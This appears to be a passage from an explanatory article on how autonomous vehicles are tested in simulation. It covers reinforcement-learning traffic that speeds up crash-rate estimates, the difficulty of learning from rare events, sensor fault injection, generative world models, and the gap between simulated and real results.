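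Feng and colleagues let almost all the simulated traffic behave naturally and interfered with one nearby vehicle at a few critical moments. A neural network learned when to interfere. They trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries out choices and receives a reward for good ones. Here the reward was higher when the choices made the estimate of the crash rate more precise. The method works like this:

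1. Recorded driving supplies the natural probability of each maneuver. Ten times a second, a simulated vehicle can change lanes to either side or choose one of 31 levels of acceleration or braking.
2. At each moment, a formula estimates the risk of a crash within about the next second, and identifies the most dangerous vehicle and maneuver.
3. Training skips every moment without such a risk and joins up the rest, which is why the method is called dense. On the two-lane highway this removed 99.78% of the time steps.
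4. The network chooses how likely the dangerous maneuver should be. The vehicle's other maneuvers keep their natural proportions.
5. If the tested car crashes, the software weights the crash by its natural probability over its sampled probability.

The method's success depended on the third step. When the researchers set the simpler task of causing as many crashes as possible, ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress, but the dense version learned to do it.

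They also tested a real car, a Lincoln hybrid running the open-source driving software Autoware. It drove on two test tracks in Michigan, a highway track at the American Center for Mobility and an urban one at Mcity, while a traffic simulator supplied virtual vehicles for it to respond to. These are the numbers of tests needed for a margin of error of 30%:

| Test | Natural traffic | Dense reinforcement learning | Speed-up |
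|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car, highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

The largest speed-ups are calculated, because nobody drove a real car through 25 million tests for comparison. The first speed-up is better supported, because the researchers did run the long simulation. Crashes were about 20,000 times as frequent with the trained traffic, but the speed-up was only 2,100-fold because the crashes had unequal weights. The method needed roughly 290 of them to reach the precision that 30 equally weighted crashes would give.

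The weighted results also matched the long simulation in the types and severity of crashes. This is a good test of the sampling, but it compares one simulation with another. Feng and colleagues call their estimate unbiased in the sense that on average it equals the one from natural simulated traffic, so it contains the same errors. They varied the other vehicles and the shape of the road, but not the weather or temporary changes such as roadworks, so the method as tested could not have found Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes.

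The study also showed that a test can cause many crashes and still misestimate the crash rate. In one variant, the network trained on data from its own latest choices. It caused more and more crashes as training went on, but the finished test underestimated the crash rate.

### Why rare events are hard to learn from

The same rarity that makes testing slow also makes training difficult. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, describe why.

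A model learns by adjusting its settings slightly after each batch of examples. Suppose one example in a batch of a million shows a pedestrian stepping out from behind a bus, and it pushes a setting one unit in the right direction. The other examples contain nothing useful about this danger, and each pushes the setting one unit up or down at random. These random pushes mostly cancel out, but they typically leave a remainder of about 1,000 units, so the one useful push makes almost no difference to the total.

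Liu and Feng prove more generally that if one example in 10^r is useful, training on all the examples gives adjustments with at least 10^r times the variance of training on the useful ones alone. In the earlier example r is 6, so the variance is at least a million times as large. The proof assumes that the ordinary examples contribute nothing on average and that the useful ones don't produce larger adjustments than the rest. Neither assumption is exactly true in practice, but the effect doesn't require them to hold exactly.

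Deciding which examples are ordinary enough to discard is difficult. In an earlier version of the article, Liu and Feng (2022) point out that a model needs near misses as well as crashes, because it has to learn both what works and what fails. The problem grows as the car improves, since a safer car gets into fewer dangerous situations.

Koopman worries about the number of different rare hazards. Liu and Feng think the shape of the distribution does not matter, because even one kind of hazard is hard to learn if it is rare enough. A fleet with both problems may wait years for its first recording of a hazard, then find that one recording barely changes the model.

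Liu and Feng propose dense reinforcement learning as one remedy. Like Olson at May Mobility, they hope for models that can reason about unfamiliar situations. They also look for ways to make dangerous situations less common. For example, roadside sensors could warn a car about someone it can't see, although Liu and Feng caution that the extra data can slow the car's decisions and make them worse.

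### Injecting faults on purpose

Engineers use simulated traffic to test how a car responds to other road users. To test how it responds to bad data, they use fault injection, which means corrupting the data on purpose and observing what the system does.

Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, published a free toolkit for this in November 2026. It has 94 routines, 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar, with four levels of severity. They cover five groups of causes:

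- Hardware, such as dead pixels in a camera or a laser that has lost power
- The environment, such as fog, or radar echoes that arrive by way of a wall
- Calibration, such as a sensor that heat or vibration has moved out of alignment
- Software, such as an error in a camera's image processing
- Combinations in which several faults interact

Most public datasets of difficult driving conditions concentrate on the weather, so the toolkit's other four groups add what those datasets mostly lack. The toolkit also labels every frame with the fault it contains, which lets researchers check whether a fault-detection program has identified the right fault. Possenti and colleagues demonstrated the toolkit on recorded images and scans. They showed what the corrupted data look like but did not measure how much worse any car drives with them.

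The timing of a fault can matter as much as its type. Two spikes 1.2 seconds apart triggered the flaw behind the dive on Qantas Flight 72, and testing with randomly timed spikes might have exposed it. Suppose a program injects pairs of spikes, each 0.4 seconds long, and starts the second at a random moment in the ten seconds after the first ends. About 4% of the pairs would have a spike in progress just as the 1.2-second hold ended. The chance that 100 pairs would all miss that moment is 0.96^100, or less than 2%. Engineers could have run this test without suspecting the flaw, because it only requires injecting a known kind of fault many times at random.

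Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, a study first posted in 2025, left the sensors alone and corrupted the description of the surroundings that a car's perception software passes to its planner. The results therefore don't depend on which sensors or recognition model the car uses. In a traffic simulator, cars crossed a junction without traffic lights while other vehicles drove across their path. The researchers ran 8,695 crossings without errors and 9,661 with one of six types:

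| Injected error | Significantly higher odds of a collision |
|---|---|
| Missed objects | Yes |
| A blind region | Yes |
| Objects that do not exist | Yes |
| Late information | Yes |
| Drift in angle | Yes |
| Drift in a straight line | No, but the car came closer to other vehicles |

The result for nonexistent objects supports Tesla's concern about false detections. The study covered a single junction, so the ranking could change elsewhere. For example, a straight-line drift might matter more in a narrow lane.

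Fault injection measures what happens if an error occurs. To calculate the risk, engineers also need to know how often the error occurs. If late information causes a crash on 2% of the crossings where it occurs, and it occurs on one crossing in 100,000, the risk is two crashes in 10 million crossings. Engineers can get the 2% from a simulator, but the rate of late information has to come from experience with real sensors.

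### Generated worlds

Until recently, engineers had to build simulated scenes by hand or reconstruct them from recordings. They now also use generative world models, which learn from large amounts of video to predict what will happen next and how the car's actions will affect it.

Waymo (2026) announced its own world model in February. The company adapted it from Google DeepMind's general model, Genie 3, and trained it to generate lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can change the weather with a written instruction, change the road layout, move other road users, or give the car a different route from the one it took in a recording. They can also convert ordinary dashcam video into what a robotaxi's sensors would have recorded. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a truck facing the wrong way and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. Waymo says the model can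 produce situations its fleet has never observed.

*World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists similar work by other developers. In DriveArena, a driving program receives generated images and returns a path. Google's Gemini Robotics team evaluates its robots' software in a simulator based on the video model Veo.

Waymo's announcement is evidence that its model can generate varied and convincing scenes, but it includes no measurement of how closely the car's behaviour in them matches its behaviour on the road. Scenes that look convincing are poor evidence of a close match. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of 200 papers on such models, warns that a video can look perfect and still be physically impossible.

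In *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) compared two driving models, Vista and Epona. The model that generated better-looking video was worse at following the car's actions. If the car brakes and the generated scene continues as though it hadn't, the test is worthless, even if the video looks good.

Oefinger and colleagues also point out that the models are trained on recordings of mostly normal human driving, which contain few hard swerves. A car in a rare emergency may need to swerve hard, and the training data then provide little basis for predicting the result. They want developers to state the conditions in which a model is reliable, design it to give no verdict outside those conditions, and show that success in the simulation predicts success on the road.

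### How well simulations match the road

A simulator can be wrong in two directions. It can miss failures that happen on the road, which creates false confidence, or produce failures that don't, which wastes engineers' time. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, found both with a small model car. They ran it around indoor tracks with obstacles and repeated the runs in a simulator. In a third version, the real car drove the track while software drew virtual objects into its real sensor data. One driving system had separate parts and used depth data from a lidar-like sensor, and the other was a single neural network that used a camera. These are the failures:

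| Driving system and track | Real car | Simulator | Virtual objects in real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate parts, difficult track | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Single network, difficult track | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Single network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The numbers are small, but the simulator was wrong in every row, too high in some and too low in others. The first error came from perception. When the planner received the obstacles' true positions, neither the real nor the simulated car failed. The simulated depth data was too clean to cause the mistakes that occurred with the real sensor. Using real sensor data in the test corrected all three rows, but this requires a real car and a track, so it loses much of the speed of simulation.

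Better images can also bring simulated results closer to real ones. In *Cam2Sim* (2026), a driving system completed a scenario in reality but failed it every time in a standard simulator. In a simulation reconstructed from camera recordings, the system completed every run and stayed closer to the path it had taken in reality.

*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) reports the most favourable figures for a generative model. It replaced real camera images with generated versions and compared the paths that a driving program planned from each. After four seconds, the two paths ended a median of 0.15 metres apart, and the choice between going and stopping agreed on 99.0% of frames. A recorded human drive also got through all 90 test events in the simulation. This is good evidence that generated images can stand in for real ones in recorded scenes. The tests can't show that an invented scene would unfold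 correctly, and the other road users in them only repeated their recorded movements, whatever the car did.

Some simulated measurements also closely match those from real driving. *Sim2Val* (2025) compared real drives with simulations of the same intersections, curves and stops, and found a high correlation for measures such as how well the car kept to the middle of its lane. Developers can use such pairs to correct the results of a larger set of simulations. Suppose the car is an average of 20 cm from the middle of its lane in 10,000 simulated events. In 100 of those events that a real car also drove, the average was 18 cm in simulation and 21 cm on the road. Adding the 3 cm difference to the 20 cm gives a corrected average of 23 cm. Developers can't do this for fatal crashes because there are far too few real ones to pair with simulations.

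There is little direct evidence about safety. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the gap between simulation and reality. Only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions. Developers most need to know whether errors in simulated sensor data change test results, but the reviewers could not determine how many studies had traced such an effect.

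### Events the simulator cannot produce

Weighting can correct how often events occur in a simulation, but it cannot account for events the simulator is unable to produce. Importance sampling therefore requires every event that could cause a crash to have a nonzero probability of being sampled.

Suppose a car's true crash rate is three in 10 million drives. Two of the three crashes happen when another car cuts in, and one happens when a passing truck hides a police officer who has told the car to stop. If the simulator contains no police officers, its estimate will settle at two in 10 million. Running it for longer shrinks the margin of error around two, so the developer becomes more confident in the wrong number. Schiaparelli's engineers had this problem because their simulated parachute opened too gently in every run.

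Developers can reply that the range of events is no longer fixed. After one robotaxi passes a school bus, engineers can rebuild the scene and vary the speeds, the light and the positions of the children thousands of times. They can also start from dashcam videos of incidents involving other cars. A generative model can combine familiar things that nobody has recorded together, and could easily produce a scene of police cars spread across a freeway to hold back traffic.

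Simulation can help find faults, but somebody still has to generate the right scene and test the system in it. Waymo published a simulation of a flooded cul-de-sac in February 2026, but in April one of its cars still drove into flood water on a 40 mph road. A useful test would have needed the right kind of road and speed, and a model that correctly predicted what deep water does to a car.

The reply is much weaker when the aim is to measure the remaining risk. Weighting a simulated event correctly requires its true probability, which nobody knows for most of the strange scenes a model can generate. The model's own frequencies don't supply it, because the model learns from video and people are far more likely to film a tornado than an ordinary commute. If a car fails in 50 of 1,000 generated emergencies, its developer can examine the 50 failures but can't calculate a crash rate from them.

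Simulating a single car also misses some failures. A world model can generate dark traffic lights, but the queue for remote assistants in San Francisco formed because a thousand cars relied on a limited staff. A simple simulation of that queue would have been more useful than a realistic simulation of the street.

A developer can check how much its simulator leaves out by comparing it with new incidents on the road. If the simulator had already produced something similar to 45 of the last 50, about a tenth of incidents are outside its range. The comparison has to come before the developer adds the new incidents to the simulator, since otherwise every incident would have a match.
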